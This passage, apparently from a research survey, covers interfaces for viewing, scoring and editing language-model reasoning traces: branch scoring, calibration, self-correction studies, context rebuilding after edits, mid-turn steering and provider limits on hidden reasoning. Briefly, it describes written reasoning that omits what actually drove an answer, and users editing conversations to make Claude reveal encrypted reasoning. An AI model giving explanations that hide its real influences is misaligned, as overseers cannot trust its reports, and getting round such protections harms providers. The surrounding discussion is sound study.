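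The software also labeled 1,260 traces from five open models. On average, a step had between 1.3 and 2.0 links from earlier steps, depending on the model and the task. A node in a tree can have only one parent, so a tree has to leave out some of these links. In the farm example, v₅ needs both the cow legs and the chicken legs, but a tree could attach it to only one. Lee and colleagues therefore use a directed acyclic graph, in which arrows always run forward but a step can have several parents. But the resulting picture is crowded, with one model, QwQ, averaging 456 steps per competition mathematics problem.

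Links like these could save a user some work. In the traces of the three reasoning models, 80% of the wrong steps had no path to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of reasoning. A user who wants to fix the answer could start with the other 20%, if the software found the right links.

Even an accurate link describes the argument in the text, which may differ from what influenced the model. Lee and colleagues compared their graphs with a method that blocks the model's access to an earlier step and measures how much the word probabilities in a later step change. These measurements predicted the graph's links no better than connecting each step to its nearest predecessors did. The measurements may be noisy when the steps are far apart, so the links could still matter to the model, but an arrow is not proof that one step produced another.

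### Alternatives within one trace

Some reasoning traces contain alternative approaches, but Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) found too few to build a display around. They write in *ReTrace* that traces "rarely have diverging paths". They tried a diagram of boxes and arrows with four experts and dropped it because most of the experts preferred layouts with a clear reading order.

The finished tool has Gemini 2.5 Pro divide a DeepSeek-R1 trace into consecutive phases: defining the problem, finding a first solution, checking it and giving the final answer. An attempt at another approach appears within the checking phase. The user can expand each phase to read the original text but cannot edit it. The checking phase contained 65% of the steps in one trace on a simple arithmetic problem and 88% in another on a reading question. If an interface drew every check as a new branch, the model would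 seem to have considered many more options than it did.

In ReasoningFlow's data, Lee and colleagues found 2,514 patterns, or about two per trace, in which a model assumed one option after another and followed up each one. This rough count leaves out alternatives that the model did not phrase as assumptions.

Alternatives are clearer in board games because every possible move is a separate option. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 9,696 traces from models playing four-in-a-row. GPT-5 turned each trace into a tree containing only the moves the playing model had explicitly considered, with the opponent's possible replies beneath them. A tree might contain one candidate move with two replies and another with none.

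These branches are real alternatives, since the model can play only one move. But the model considered them all in a single run, so its analysis of the first move was already in the context when it analyzed the second. The extracted trees contained no ratings, so the researchers had to estimate the value of each position with their own formula. The deeper parts of the trees had almost no effect on the move the model chose, so a branch's length did not show that the model had relied on it.

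A model can also write text that looks like a scored search. *ReasonGraph* (Li, Shareghi and Collier, 2025) describes a tool that prompts the model to reason by beam search and score each node from 0 to 1. The model writes the nodes and scores with tags, and a program draws them as a tree. In one example, a journalist wants to become a book editor. The steps on the freelance editing path score 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, a total of 1.8, while those on the path through a publishing course and then an internship score 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8, a total of 2.2.

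The picture resembles the tree in iToT, but no search program generated the branches. The prompt includes an instruction to explore paths fully "regardless of intermediate scores", and nothing stops the model from continuing a poor branch. The model also has the earlier branches and their scores in its context while it writes the later ones. ReasonGraph reads correctly formatted output almost without error, but this only means that the drawing matches the text. It had no editing functions at the time, though its developers planned to add them.

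### The same edit in two kinds of tree

Two branches from the same node in Hippo are usually different parts of one argument, whereas in a searched tree they are usually competing ways to continue. For example, beach destinations and the budget can be separate branches, and a good answer should take both into account.

Ignoring a branch in iToT keeps it out of the context, whereas in Hippo everything the user leaves alone remains in the reasoning text from which the model writes its answer. Someone used to iToT could see a wrong assumption in Hippo, move on to a better branch and expect the assumption to have no effect.

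A drawn tree also contains only what the model wrote. If the model never considered a mountain holiday, Hippo has no rejected mountain branch to bring back, and the user has to add one. The branches also usually have no scores by which to compare them. The confidence score in Vis-CoT applies to the wording of one step and does not rank that step against alternatives.

The table compares the designs, with iToT as the example of a real search.

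| Design | Source of the branches | Scores shown | What the user can do | When it interrupts the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iToT | alternative next steps from separate continuations | the model's ranking | choose or add a thought | at every layer |
| Hippo | topics in one trace, found by a second model | none | edit, delete, add, regenerate or collapse nodes | at nodes flagged for input |
| Vis-CoT | steps of one trace, in order | confidence for each step | flag, prune or add a step | never; the user edits a finished trace |
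| Schröppel | steps and references tagged by the reasoning model | none | comment on a step and regenerate from there | never; the user comments on a finished trace |
| ReasonDiag | premises of each step, found by a second model | error warnings | inspect and filter | never |
| ReasonGraph, beam search view | paths and scores written in one output | the model's score for each node | inspect | never |
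| ReTrace | phases of one trace, found by a second model | none | inspect | never |

A drawn tree can gain real branches if the software has the model continue separately after each edit. Conklin and North propose this for whole conversations. Their prototype links each node to the sentence it came from, but edits that change the model's context are only planned. Each edit would start a new branch with its own context and a record of what the user changed, while the original exchange would stay as it was. The user could then compare two continuations that the model wrote from different starting points.

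## How far can the model's scores for its own branches be trusted?

Interfaces compute the score next to a branch in different ways. iToT asks the model to rank its thoughts, Vis-CoT averages word probabilities, and RELIC counts how many answers agree. A person choosing a branch wants to know how likely the model is to reach a right answer from there. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?*, call this probability recoverability. They estimate it by having the model finish the same branch many times and counting the right answers. This requires an answer key, so researchers can use recoverability to test a score, but a user with a new question has to rely on a substitute.

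Recoverability is also different from correctness. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026) examined 2,017 faulty solutions, of which 231 still ended in the right answer. Conversely, a step can be true without bringing the solution any closer to an answer.

### What each score measures

| Score | How the software gets it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
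| Rating of one thought | the model grades a single state, for instance from 1 to 5 | many thoughts can get the same grade |
| Comparative vote | the model sees several thoughts and picks or ranks them | there is a winner even if every option is bad |
| Mean log-probability | the program averages the probabilities of a step's tokens | it measures how predictable the wording is |
| Agreement among samples | the program counts how many finished answers match | samples can share a mistake |
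| Verifier score | a separate model grades a step or a finished answer | it has errors of its own |

A model's comparison of two candidates can depend on which one it sees first. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, reports that an earlier scorer had learned to prefer whichever candidate came first. Scoring every pair in both orders removed the bias.

Agreement among samples is most useful when mistakes are random, because random mistakes rarely lead to the same wrong answer. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* that extra samples reduce random variation but may not correct an error that the samples share. For example, if 45% of samples misread a question in the same way and 35% get it right, taking more samples makes the wrong answer more likely to win the vote.

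Verifiers come in two main kinds. A process reward model grades each step, and an outcome reward model grades only the finished answer. The grade is often the probability the verifier gives to the word "Yes" when it judges a step. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) adds an estimate of how reliable that probability is. If μ is the probability and κ grows with its reliability, the adjusted score is

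s = μ − 0.5 · √( μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1) ).

A step with μ = 0.80 and κ = 3 gets a score of 0.70, while a step with μ = 0.75 and κ = 99 gets 0.73. The second step now ranks higher because the first step's probability was less reliable.

Verifiers also differ in which other steps affect a step's score. The verifier in *PRISM* (2026) gives each step +1, 0 or −1, and a step that depends on a wrong one gets −1 even if its own arithmetic is correct. One mistake can therefore produce several −1s in a row. *GPRM* (2026) scores a step partly by whether later steps make reasonable use of it, so the program has to extend each candidate to a full solution before scoring it. This is slow in a live interface, where the user is waiting for the next layer.

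Some systems add several scores together. Wei and colleagues describe one that takes a weighted sum of an estimated value, a step grade and an outcome grade. A user who sees only the total cannot tell which of the three made it high.

### Word probabilities

Pather and colleagues define the confidence score in Vis-CoT as the average log-probability of the tokens in a step. For a step of m tokens,

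cᵢ = (1/m) · Σₖ log P(tₖ | t₁ … tₖ₋₁, C),

where the sum runs from k = 1 to m and C is the text before the step. Suppose a step has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. Their natural logarithms are about −0.105, −0.105 and −1.204, so the score is −0.47. Converting back from logarithms gives 0.62, the geometric mean of the three probabilities.

The average keeps long steps from scoring low just because they are long. The product of the three probabilities is 0.24, and it would shrink with every further token. But averaging also hides isolated low probabilities. If the token with probability 0.3 is in a step of thirty tokens and the other 29 have probability 0.9, the geometric mean rises to 0.87. That one token may be the only one that matters, such as a "not" or a minus sign.

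A fluent false step can score high for the same reason. In the farm example, the step 23 − 8 = 15 is wrong only in its minus sign, since the farmer bought eight chickens. Once the model has written "23 − 8 =", the token 15 is nearly certain, because the subtraction is correct. If the model has misread "buys" as "sells", the minus sign will have a high probability too, and the error won't show in the score.

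Pather and colleagues report no test of whether the score tracks correctness. Kirin tested a similar measure, based on token probabilities, on logic puzzles with a 2.6-billion-parameter model. The results are given as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Over the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated an answer, token probabilities reached 0.515, while a small classifier using the model's internal activity reached 0.758. A language model trained to judge the same 48 tokens of text did about as well as the classifier, so the text contained information about correctness that the token probabilities did not capture.

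Some of the classifier's success may come from recognizing hard questions, which would not help in choosing between two branches for the same question. When Kirin compared a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the classifier still scored the right one higher 74% of the time, but there were only 73 such pairs.

### Calibration

A model's scores are calibrated if they match how often it is right. Among 100 steps that a model scores at 90%, about 90 should be correct. If only 60 are, the model is overconfident by 30 percentage points.

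A calibrated score can still be useless for choosing between branches. In the made-up example below, six of the ten branches on the screen are correct.

| Scorer | Score for each right branch | Score for each wrong branch | Calibrated? | Helps to choose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% | yes | no, every branch ties |
| B | 99% | 97% | no | yes, the right branches always rank higher |

Scorer B would be better for picking a branch but dangerous for deciding whether to accept it, because a user would take 97% to mean the branch is nearly safe.

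*LUCID* (2026) shows that a model can become more accurate at judging reasoning steps by being less strict, while hardly getting better at telling sound steps from unsound ones. GPT-5 mini judged 1,000 steps from mathematical solutions and rejected too many sound ones. A correction cut the gap between the share of steps the model passed and the share that were sound from 7.8 percentage points to 0.9, and raised accuracy from 79.0% to 85.7%. But 91.6% of the steps were sound, so passing every step would have scored 91.6%. On a subset with equal numbers of sound and unsound steps, the correction raised accuracy only from 57.1% to 58.3%.

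### Can a model judge its own reasoning?

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether models could improve their answers by reviewing them. The models answered a question, criticized their answer and then answered again. After two rounds, GPT-4's accuracy on school arithmetic had dropped from 95.5% to 89.0%, and GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about common sense had dropped from 75.8% to 41.8%.

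Earlier studies had reported gains because their software used the answer key to stop the loop as soon as the model was right. When Huang and colleagues used the key this way, GPT-3.5 rose to 89.7% on the same multiple-choice questions. Without the key, the model changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse on the arithmetic problems. The wording of the review prompt also affected accuracy. Llama 2 solved 62.0% of the arithmetic problems at first. One round of review cut this to 43.5% with a prompt to look for "any serious problems", but only to 58.0% with a prompt to verify the answer and explain.

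Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested whether models can find mistakes separately from whether they can fix them, in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected 2,186 reasoning traces on tasks such as sorting words and tracking shuffled objects. People without special expertise labeled the first mistake in most of the traces and agreed with one another almost perfectly. GPT-4, the best of five models, correctly located the first mistake or correctly reported that there was none in only 52.9% of cases. When the researchers told a model where the mistake was, it could often correct the answer.

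More careful checking did not reliably help. When GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning about every step, its accuracy rose from 65% to 91% on the shuffled objects but fell from 68% to 10% on logical deduction. Tyen and colleagues suggest that each extra check gives the model another chance to report a mistake that isn't there. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reported that models still struggled to find the first error in a student's solution, even when given the correct solution.

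The best current models do much better at this. Theron gave Claude Opus 5.5 the reference solution and had it check traces from ProcessBench, a set of mathematical solutions in which people have marked the first error. It found the exact step in 85 of 100 faulty traces and wrongly flagged an error in only three of 100 correct ones. However, it was checking other models' work against a reference solution, which a model scoring its own branches doesn't have.

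In Theron's main experiment, four models with 7 to 15 billion parameters solved mathematics problems and, after every step, stated their confidence in that step and in the solution so far. At the first wrong step, their average confidence was between 95% and 99.9%. Among steps at the same position in a solution, their confidence distinguished correct steps from wrong ones about as well as guessing would, with an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.56.

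Llama's confidence in the solution so far fell by ten points or more at 8.7% of its errors and at 4.1% of comparable correct steps. The other models' confidence fell that much at 1.6% or fewer of their errors. A drop was therefore weak evidence of an error, and the lack of one was almost no evidence that a step was right.

The models' scores also failed to account for how uncertainty accumulates across steps. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of being right given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all ten are right is only about 60%. The scores mostly reflected confidence in the latest step rather than in all the steps so far. In an interface, such scores would make a long branch look as safe as a short one.

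All four models date from 2024, and none is a reasoning model. But being better at solving problems doesn't seem to be enough to make a model good at evaluating its own work. *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (2026) found only a weak link between the two abilities on all four benchmarks. On a mathematics test, the reasoning model OpenThinker2-7B solved 86.7% of the problems and Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B solved 76.6%, yet their self-evaluation accuracy was almost the same, at 62.2% and 62.6%. These models are small too, so the result may not apply to the largest ones.

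### How accurate a scorer has to be

A tree search acts on scores at every level, so it needs a better scorer than a program that only picks among finished answers does. A scorer that makes the right choice 80% of the time gets five choices in a row right only 33% of the time, and one that is right 90% of the time does so 59% of the time. Keeping several states at each level reduces this problem, as it did in the Game of 24 example.

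Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, tested how a scorer's accuracy affects tree search on school arithmetic and on turning questions into database queries. They used the known answers to simulate scorers, then inverted some of the scores to make the scorers less accurate. When the scorer was right 80% of the time or less, tree search did worse than two simpler methods, picking the best finished program and revising a program repeatedly. Its results improved sharply at 90%. It was also at least 10 to 20 times slower. Even with a perfect scorer, tree search reached only 76.2% on one of the database tests, compared with 71.0% for picking the best finished program.

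Real scorers mostly fell short. Given a right and a wrong program, GPT-4 Turbo scored the right one higher about 76% of the time on both database tests and 94% of the time on arithmetic. CodeLlama-13B did so 49% of the time on the harder database test, no better than chance. In half of a sample of its errors on that test, it had scored a query that would not run above the right one.

Running the programs made the scores more accurate. When Chen and colleagues rejected programs that failed and showed CodeLlama the results of the others, its accuracy on the harder test rose from 49% to 80%. The better scores improved all three methods, but tree search still did not significantly beat simple picking. The search finished each partial program before scoring it, so the scorers judged only completed programs. A user watching a growing tree usually sees partial programs, which models had struggled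 to judge in preliminary tests.

Theron derives a similar threshold for warnings about a single step. A correct warning can lead the model to repair an error, but a false alarm can make it abandon good reasoning. If warnings raise the success rate by Δ_err on wrong steps and lower it by Δ_clean on right ones, they pay off only when the share of warnings that are correct is above

Δ_clean / (Δ_err + Δ_clean).

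A low confidence mark raised Llama's result by about 10.2 points when it followed a wrong step and lowered it by 13.0 points when it followed a right one, so at least 56% of the marks had to follow wrong steps for the marks to help overall. Under the same instructions, this threshold ranged from 36% to 67% for the other models.

This is hard to reach because wrong steps are rare. Suppose 84 of 1,000 steps are wrong, the same share as in *LUCID*. A checker that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the correct steps would give 67 correct warnings and 92 false ones, so only 42% of its warnings would be correct, which is too few for Llama.

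### Choosing between branches

The branches a user sees all belong to the same question and often continue from the same step. A scorer can do well in a general test by recognizing easy questions, but still be of little use for choosing between these branches. Xiong and colleagues found that some verifiers separated good steps from bad ones across many problems but did much worse when the alternatives continued from the same step.

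They also compared ways of choosing an answer, using three reasoning models and five sets of competition mathematics problems. Every method in the table chose among eight finished solutions, except the single solution and the trained gate.

| How the answer was chosen | Qwen3-14B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single solution | 54.5% | 25.1% | 56.7% |
| Majority vote | 62.4% | 30.2% | 70.6% |
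| Verifier that grades answers | 61.3% | 32.5% | 67.7% |
| Verifier that grades steps | 54.6% | 24.2% | 58.1% |
| The model's own choice | 65.1% | 13.6% | 70.5% |
| Trained gate that rejects steps | 64.6% | 30.5% | 66.8% |

Grading the steps barely improved on a single solution, while counting votes helped all three models. Two of the models did about as well as the vote, or better, when they chose among their own solutions. But the weakest model lost almost half its accuracy when it chose for itself, which was much worse than picking one of its solutions at random.

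The gate in the last row is a small addition to the model, trained partly on pairs of good and bad steps from the same point. It either accepts the next step or has the model write another. Leaving out the training on pairs cut Qwen's result from 64.6% to 58.5%. This suggests that a model can learn to compare its own branches, but needs specific training to do so. The gate used 1.2 to 1.4 times as many tokens as a single solution, whereas generating eight solutions used at least seven times as many.

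Even a good scorer may find little difference between branches. Xiong and colleagues took 27 alternative next steps from one point in a Qwen solution and had the model finish each of them 16 times. The median recoverability was 94%, and only two steps were at 50% or below. A user who saw five such steps ranked from best to worst would mostly be looking at differences too small to matter. It is more useful to know which branch, if any, is bad. Small differences are also very hard to measure. The researchers calculated that detecting a typical change of five percentage points between two steps would take about 1,600 continuations from each.

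Stronger verifiers can improve accuracy substantially once there are finished answers to compare. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), using a language model as a verifier to choose among several answers raised accuracy from 71.5% to 90.0% on AIME, a mathematics competition, and from 23.5% to 33.0% on a set of software repairs. The method also helped agents choose single actions, and their success rate rose steadily as the number of candidates per step grew from one to nine.

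The best way to score a branch depends on whether something outside the model can check it. If the branch contains code or calculations, the result of running them should outrank any rating. If the question has one short answer but no such check is available, letting several branches finish and seeing whether they agree is better than relying on the model's confidence halfway through. Kirin found that, once several samples had finished, combining their agreement with the early signal from the model's internal activity did not measurably improve decisions about which answers to withhold.

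Rankings are most likely to mislead early in a solution, when the branches are unfinished and the model has misunderstood the question in the same way in all of them. The student in the iToT graph proof avoided a bad top-ranked step only because the same approach had failed before. A travel plan or an essay may have no right answer for a score to predict, and a user who disagrees with the top choice may want something else.

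## Does editing or pruning a branch change what the model does next?

An edit affects the model's next output only if it changes the context. Editing does not retrain the model, and nothing from an earlier attempt carries over except the text the model receives. After an edit, the interface has to build a new context from the steps the user kept and the text the user wrote, then run the model on it. A deleted idea can still come back if another part of the context repeats it or the model generates it again.

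### How the interface rebuilds the context

In Vis-CoT, the program traces the path from the first step to the point where the user intervened. If the user adds a step s_new under the node vₚ, Pather and colleagues define the new context as

C = Concat({ sⱼ : vⱼ is on the path from v₁ to vₚ and σⱼ = valid }) ⊕ s_new.

The program joins the text of all unflagged steps on the path and puts the user's step at the end. It then asks the model to "continue the reasoning from here" and attaches the model's output to the graph, below the user's step.

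In the version of the farm example with the wrong step 23 − 8 = 15, the user adds the correct step, 23 + 8 = 31, under the first step. The model then receives the number of cows and the corrected number of chickens. It doesn't receive the wrong step or anything after it, because those are on the other path.

Hippo keeps a single text and changes it in place. *Interactive Reasoning* describes how the program sends DeepSeek-R1 the user's question, followed by the edited reasoning between the markers that normally enclose the model's own reasoning. The model then writes only the answer. The template doesn't mark which words came from the user, so the model receives them as if it had written them.

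| | Vis-CoT | Hippo |
|---|---|---|
| Text before the edit | stays, except for flagged steps | stays |
| Text after the edit | left out | stays unless the user deletes it |
| What the model writes next | more reasoning, then an answer | the answer |
| Main risk | losing later steps that were correct | later text that contradicts the edit |

Suppose a user planning a spring break trip changes the budget to $600, but a later node still lists a Caribbean cruise as the best choice. Hippo's model receives both statements and may either apply the new budget or repeat the old conclusion. Vis-CoT would drop the cruise recommendation and have the model generate a new one, but it would also drop anything useful that came later, such as a comparison of the weather.

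Information that a user adds in an edit can affect the model's answer. One person who tried Hippo added that a friend tended to "gaslight", and the new answer included advice for when the friend did so. The original question had not mentioned gaslighting, so the advice probably came from the edit. It is harder to tell from an answer whether a deletion worked, because the model might have left the idea out anyway.

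### How a deleted idea can return

Pruning a bad step does little by itself to stop the model from repeating it, because the context returns to almost what it was just before the model wrote the step. If the step had a 60% probability then, it will come back about 60% of the time, and a user who prunes it twice will see it return both times in about 36% of cases. At a temperature near zero, the model will probably write the same step every time.

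The farm example avoided this problem because the user stopped after pruning the farmer's legs. Pather and colleagues' algorithm for Vis-CoT, however, requests a continuation after every intervention. If the model had continued from 98, it could have added the farmer's legs again, since nothing in the context ruled them out. A user who wants to continue is safer adding a step such as "count only the animals' legs". Choosing a different branch in iToT also changes the context more than pruning does, because the alternative thought replaces the rejected one.

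Conversations are harder to clean up, because an idea from one reasoning trace can spread to answers, summaries and later questions. Conklin and North propose rules for this in their design for a shared workspace. The software would store each question with its answer and any available reasoning, and an edit would start a new branch. They write the new context as

C[b′] = Assemble(C[b], Δ, capabilities),

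where C[b] is the context of the old branch, Δ is the user's edit, and the capabilities are the operations the provider allows. The table applies their rules to common edits.

| What the user does | What changes in the new context | What the edit does not guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Hides a passage on the screen | nothing | that the model ignores the passage |
| Removes a whole exchange | the question, answer and reasoning are gone | that no later answer or summary repeats the idea |
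| Removes part of the reasoning | the passage is gone, if the provider allows this | that the answer in the same exchange omits the idea |
| Rewrites an answer | the new version replaces the old one, labeled as a human revision | that other answers agree with the revision |
| Adds a comment or a "like" | the software includes it as labeled human feedback | that the model follows it |

For instance, a user might delete a passage in which the model assumed that they wanted a cheap trip. If the answer recommending hostels stays in the context, the model can infer the same preference from it. Conklin and North therefore propose that the software look for restatements of the deleted idea and mark material that may depend on it for the user to review or regenerate. This search can miss restatements that use different words.

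The user would see a preview of what the new context keeps, leaves out and replaces, and the software would have to send exactly that. Conklin and North separate checking what was sent from checking whether the model does what the user wanted. In one of their examples, someone asks for the "brother animal of a fox" and then comments that it may come from a children's book. The software can confirm that the comment reached the model, but the model could still answer with a real relative of the fox.

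These rules are an untested specification. Conklin and North plan to compare edits with ordinary follow-up messages, giving both the same amount of computation and generating several continuations for each. They will record whether the requested change happens, whether the deleted idea returns, and whether the model still meets requirements that the edit did not touch.

### When the user changes the goal midway

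A model may also act on part of a new instruction but still answer the original question. *STEERSEARCH* (Thakur, Liao and colleagues, 2026) measured this in models that search a Wikipedia-style text collection while they reason. In the paper's example, the user asks which team Louis Dunbar played for. After the model finds that it was the Harlem Globetrotters, the user interrupts to ask how many countries the team has played in. The model may look up the number and still answer "Harlem Globetrotters". The paper calls this answer-target anchoring.

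The test used questions that require several linked facts, each split into a series of smaller questions. The model received these one at a time while it was working, and was scored only on whether its answer to the last one exactly matched the reference answer.

The table gives the average accuracy, across four sets of questions, of small Qwen models trained in two ways. Search-R1, an existing method, trains a model to search and reason about a question that stays the same. SteerSearch, the new method, adds training examples in which the question changes midway.

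| How the questions arrived | Qwen2.5-3B, Search-R1 | Qwen2.5-3B, SteerSearch | Qwen3-4B, Search-R1 | Qwen3-4B, SteerSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original question, not split | 33.9% | 36.1% | 41.5% | 42.3% |
| First small question only | 55.4% | 58.8% | 62.0% | 63.1% |
| All small questions at the start | 16.5% | 30.6% | 34.3% | 38.7% |
| Small questions one at a time, midway | 11.1% | 31.3% | 36.6% | 44.6% |

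With Search-R1 training, the weaker model lost two thirds of its accuracy when the questions arrived midway, while the stronger one lost about five percentage points. The timing of the questions explains only a small part of this. The weaker model also did badly when it received all the small questions at the start, and the stronger model did slightly worse than when they arrived midway. This suggests that the main difficulty was knowing which of several questions to answer.

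SteerSearch training largely removed this difficulty. Part of the improvement could have come from seeing split questions in training, so the researchers also trained a Search-R1 model on the same questions, with each one given in full at the start. SteerSearch still did substantially better. It also improved results on conversations people had written, so the benefit was not limited to artificially split questions.

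The training interrupts the model at different points. If the model has answered an earlier question, the program removes that answer from the context but keeps the reasoning and search results. In the Globetrotters example, the model can still find the team's name in the text it retrieved.

In a further test, old reasoning left in the context did relatively little harm, while old finished answers did more, especially for Qwen3. An interface that lets users change the goal should therefore deal with the old answer first, even if the abandoned reasoning takes up much more of the screen. When users are instead correcting a factual mistake, the faulty reasoning may be what they most need to remove.

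An optional addition rewards the model when its reasoning moves towards the new goal. The program computes

Δ(h) = sim(h, p) − sim(h, n),

where h is a passage of reasoning after the interruption, p is the user's requests including the new one, n is the requests before it, and sim is the cosine similarity of their embeddings. If h has a similarity of 0.7 with p and 0.6 with n, Δ is 0.1, and the positive value counts as a move towards the new goal. This reward raised the weaker model's accuracy from 31.3% to 39.6% but the stronger model's only from 44.6% to 45.1%.

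The weaker model's reasoning failed to move towards the new goal after 3.6% of interruptions, down from 15.3%, and the stronger model's after 4.8%, down from 6.5%. Some improvement was to be expected, because this measure uses the same similarity scores as the reward. The higher accuracy is better evidence that the reward helped.

Accuracy fell as interruptions increased, with either kind of training. SteerSearch's advantage narrowed in a model with 14 billion parameters, because the Search-R1 version was already better at following the change. The largest current models may need little special training for this, although Thakur and colleagues did not test any.

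Commercial systems have started to accept such interruptions. According to OpenAI's *Mid-turn steering*, developers can send a new instruction to a GPT-6 model while it is responding. The server queues the instruction and confirms receipt. After the model finishes its current piece of output and any hosted tools already running, such as search, are done, the server starts a new response that includes the instruction. If the model is waiting for a result from the developer's own software, the instruction stays in the queue until the result arrives.

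The confirmation therefore does not mean that the model has acted on the instruction. Steering also does not change earlier output or undo actions the model has already taken, such as sending an email. If the connection breaks, the instruction may be lost, because the server does not store it with the original response. An interface that shows "instruction received" should show separately when the model starts the new response.

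### Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. If it isn't, correcting a step may not change the answer, because the answer depended on something else. Conklin and North note that written explanations can omit influences on an answer. For example, a model might recommend a hotel mainly because the user mentioned it first, but write a paragraph about its location. Deleting that paragraph would not remove the influence of the user's mention.

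However, an unchanged answer does not prove that the reasoning was unfaithful. If a user deletes the step that gives 36 cow legs in the farm example, the model can recalculate that number from the nine cows. It may also have been able to solve such a simple problem without writing any steps. In either case, the answer would still be 98.

The text of a trace clearly has some influence on the answer, since Theron's low confidence marks changed how often Llama reached the right one. But a single step often matters little. Most of the alternative steps that Xiong and colleagues tested usually led to the right answer, so a user who replaced one with another would often have seen different reasoning but the same answer. Because the model could reach that answer by several routes, this result is weak evidence about whether its reasoning was faithful. Correcting a premise may also leave the conclusion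 unchanged, because Lee and colleagues' measurements suggest that a step can follow logically from a premise without having been influenced by it.

A user who wants to know whether an edit mattered would have to generate several continuations with it and several without it. If E is the edited context and O the original, the effect on an answer A is

P(A | E) − P(A | O).

Comparing one answer from before an edit with one from after it can be misleading. Suppose a model recommends Cancun in 60% of runs and Miami in 40%, and the edit doesn't change these rates. The two answers will still differ 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), and the user will naturally attribute the difference to the edit.

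Twenty continuations from each context are enough to detect a large effect. If Cancun appears 12 times without the edit and three times with it, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Detecting small effects takes far more runs. Conklin and North suggest a feature that would let users remove a passage, rerun the task and inspect the difference, and they also call for repeated runs. Such a test shows how the answer depends on the context, but not what happens inside the model.

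Models also increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which leaves the user less to edit.

### What providers let users see and change

By late 2026, the largest American providers did not give developers the raw reasoning of their main models. OpenAI offers a summary on request. Anthropic's *Thinking* states that developers receive either a summary or an empty field. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, its service returns only the final output unless a developer switches on summaries. By contrast, DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* states that its service returns the full reasoning text.

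Editing a summary of the model's reasoning does not by itself change what the model does next, because the model does not reason from the summary. Anthropic has a different model write the summaries, and the reasoning model never receives them. A reply in the *Massive Regression* thread on Google's developer forum describes the Gemini 2.5 models' summaries as "purely cosmetic". An interface could draw a tree from a summary and let the user rewrite its nodes, but the edits would have no effect unless the software also sent them to the model as an ordinary message.

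The hidden reasoning can still affect later answers. The services return it encrypted, or keep it on their own servers, so that the model can reuse it in the next turn. Google's *Thought signatures* requires developers to send these encrypted records back when a conversation continues. Anthropic's software decrypts the returned record and restores the original reasoning. If a developer types text into an empty readable field, the server ignores it.

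Providers have also restricted changes to the conversation around the hidden reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that a user could edit the earlier conversation to get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning. Other companies could then train their models on this text, which is called distillation. The rules below are meant to prevent this, but they also affect people who edit a conversation for ordinary reasons.

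| Service | What the developer can read | What happens after an edit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 | a summary, on request | inserting or changing earlier text removes the hidden reasoning that came after it |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 | a summary, on request | changing earlier text causes an error, unless the developer agrees to lose the affected reasoning |
| Google, Gemini 3 | a summary, on request | the developer still has to return the encrypted records |
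| DeepSeek | the full text | the service ignores reasoning from earlier turns, unless the model used tools |

Anthropic applies its rule to every developer account that uses Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2. For Fable 5.1 and three other recent models, the rule covers only accounts created since August 31, 2026.

If a user corrects the budget in an earlier message, GPT-6.2 no longer receives the hidden reasoning that came after the old budget. This can help a user who wants the model to reason afresh from the correction. However, the model may have to repeat useful work, and Anthropic warns that removing reasoning can greatly increase the number of tokens the model writes.

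Deleting a message can be less effective than correcting it. According to OpenAI's documentation, removing a whole item does not by itself remove the later reasoning. If a user deletes the message that gave the budget, hidden reasoning from a later turn may still be based on it. Some models have a setting that leaves out reasoning from earlier turns, which avoids this problem. Conklin and North point out more generally that deleting visible text does not prove an idea is gone while hidden data remain. An answer consistent with the deletion does not prove it either.

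Even when a user has access to the full reasoning text, editing it may not change what the model does next. In a conversation without tools, DeepSeek's service discards the reasoning from earlier turns, so a user could rewrite all of it without changing the next answer. When the model has used tools, the developer has to send the reasoning back in full.

Hippo's method is most practical with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The designers used DeepSeek-R1 through a hosting company and could insert their own text into the model's reasoning. This isn't possible with Anthropic's current models, because Anthropic's service rejects edits to the reasoning in the model's latest message and requests where the developer writes the start of the answer for the model to continue.

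Interfaces such as iToT avoid most of these limits because the model writes its thoughts as ordinary output, which the software can copy into a new request. Vis-CoT can do the same with its written steps. But a current reasoning model may also do hidden reasoning before it writes each step. Developers cannot turn this off in GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so with these models the user can correct the visible step but not the hidden reasoning behind it.

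Going back to an earlier point is often simpler than editing. OpenAI's *conversation state* describes how developers can start a new branch from an earlier response, as long as the service still has it. If the unwanted idea was already present at that point, Conklin and North recommend a fresh request that contains only what the user wants to keep. The model then loses its earlier hidden reasoning, but the user knows exactly what text the interface has sent.

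## Do answers improve when people choose or correct branches?

A person can pick a right branch only if the model has written one. The chance of a right answer is therefore the product of two probabilities:

P(right answer) = P(at least one branch is right) · P(the person picks a right one when there is one).

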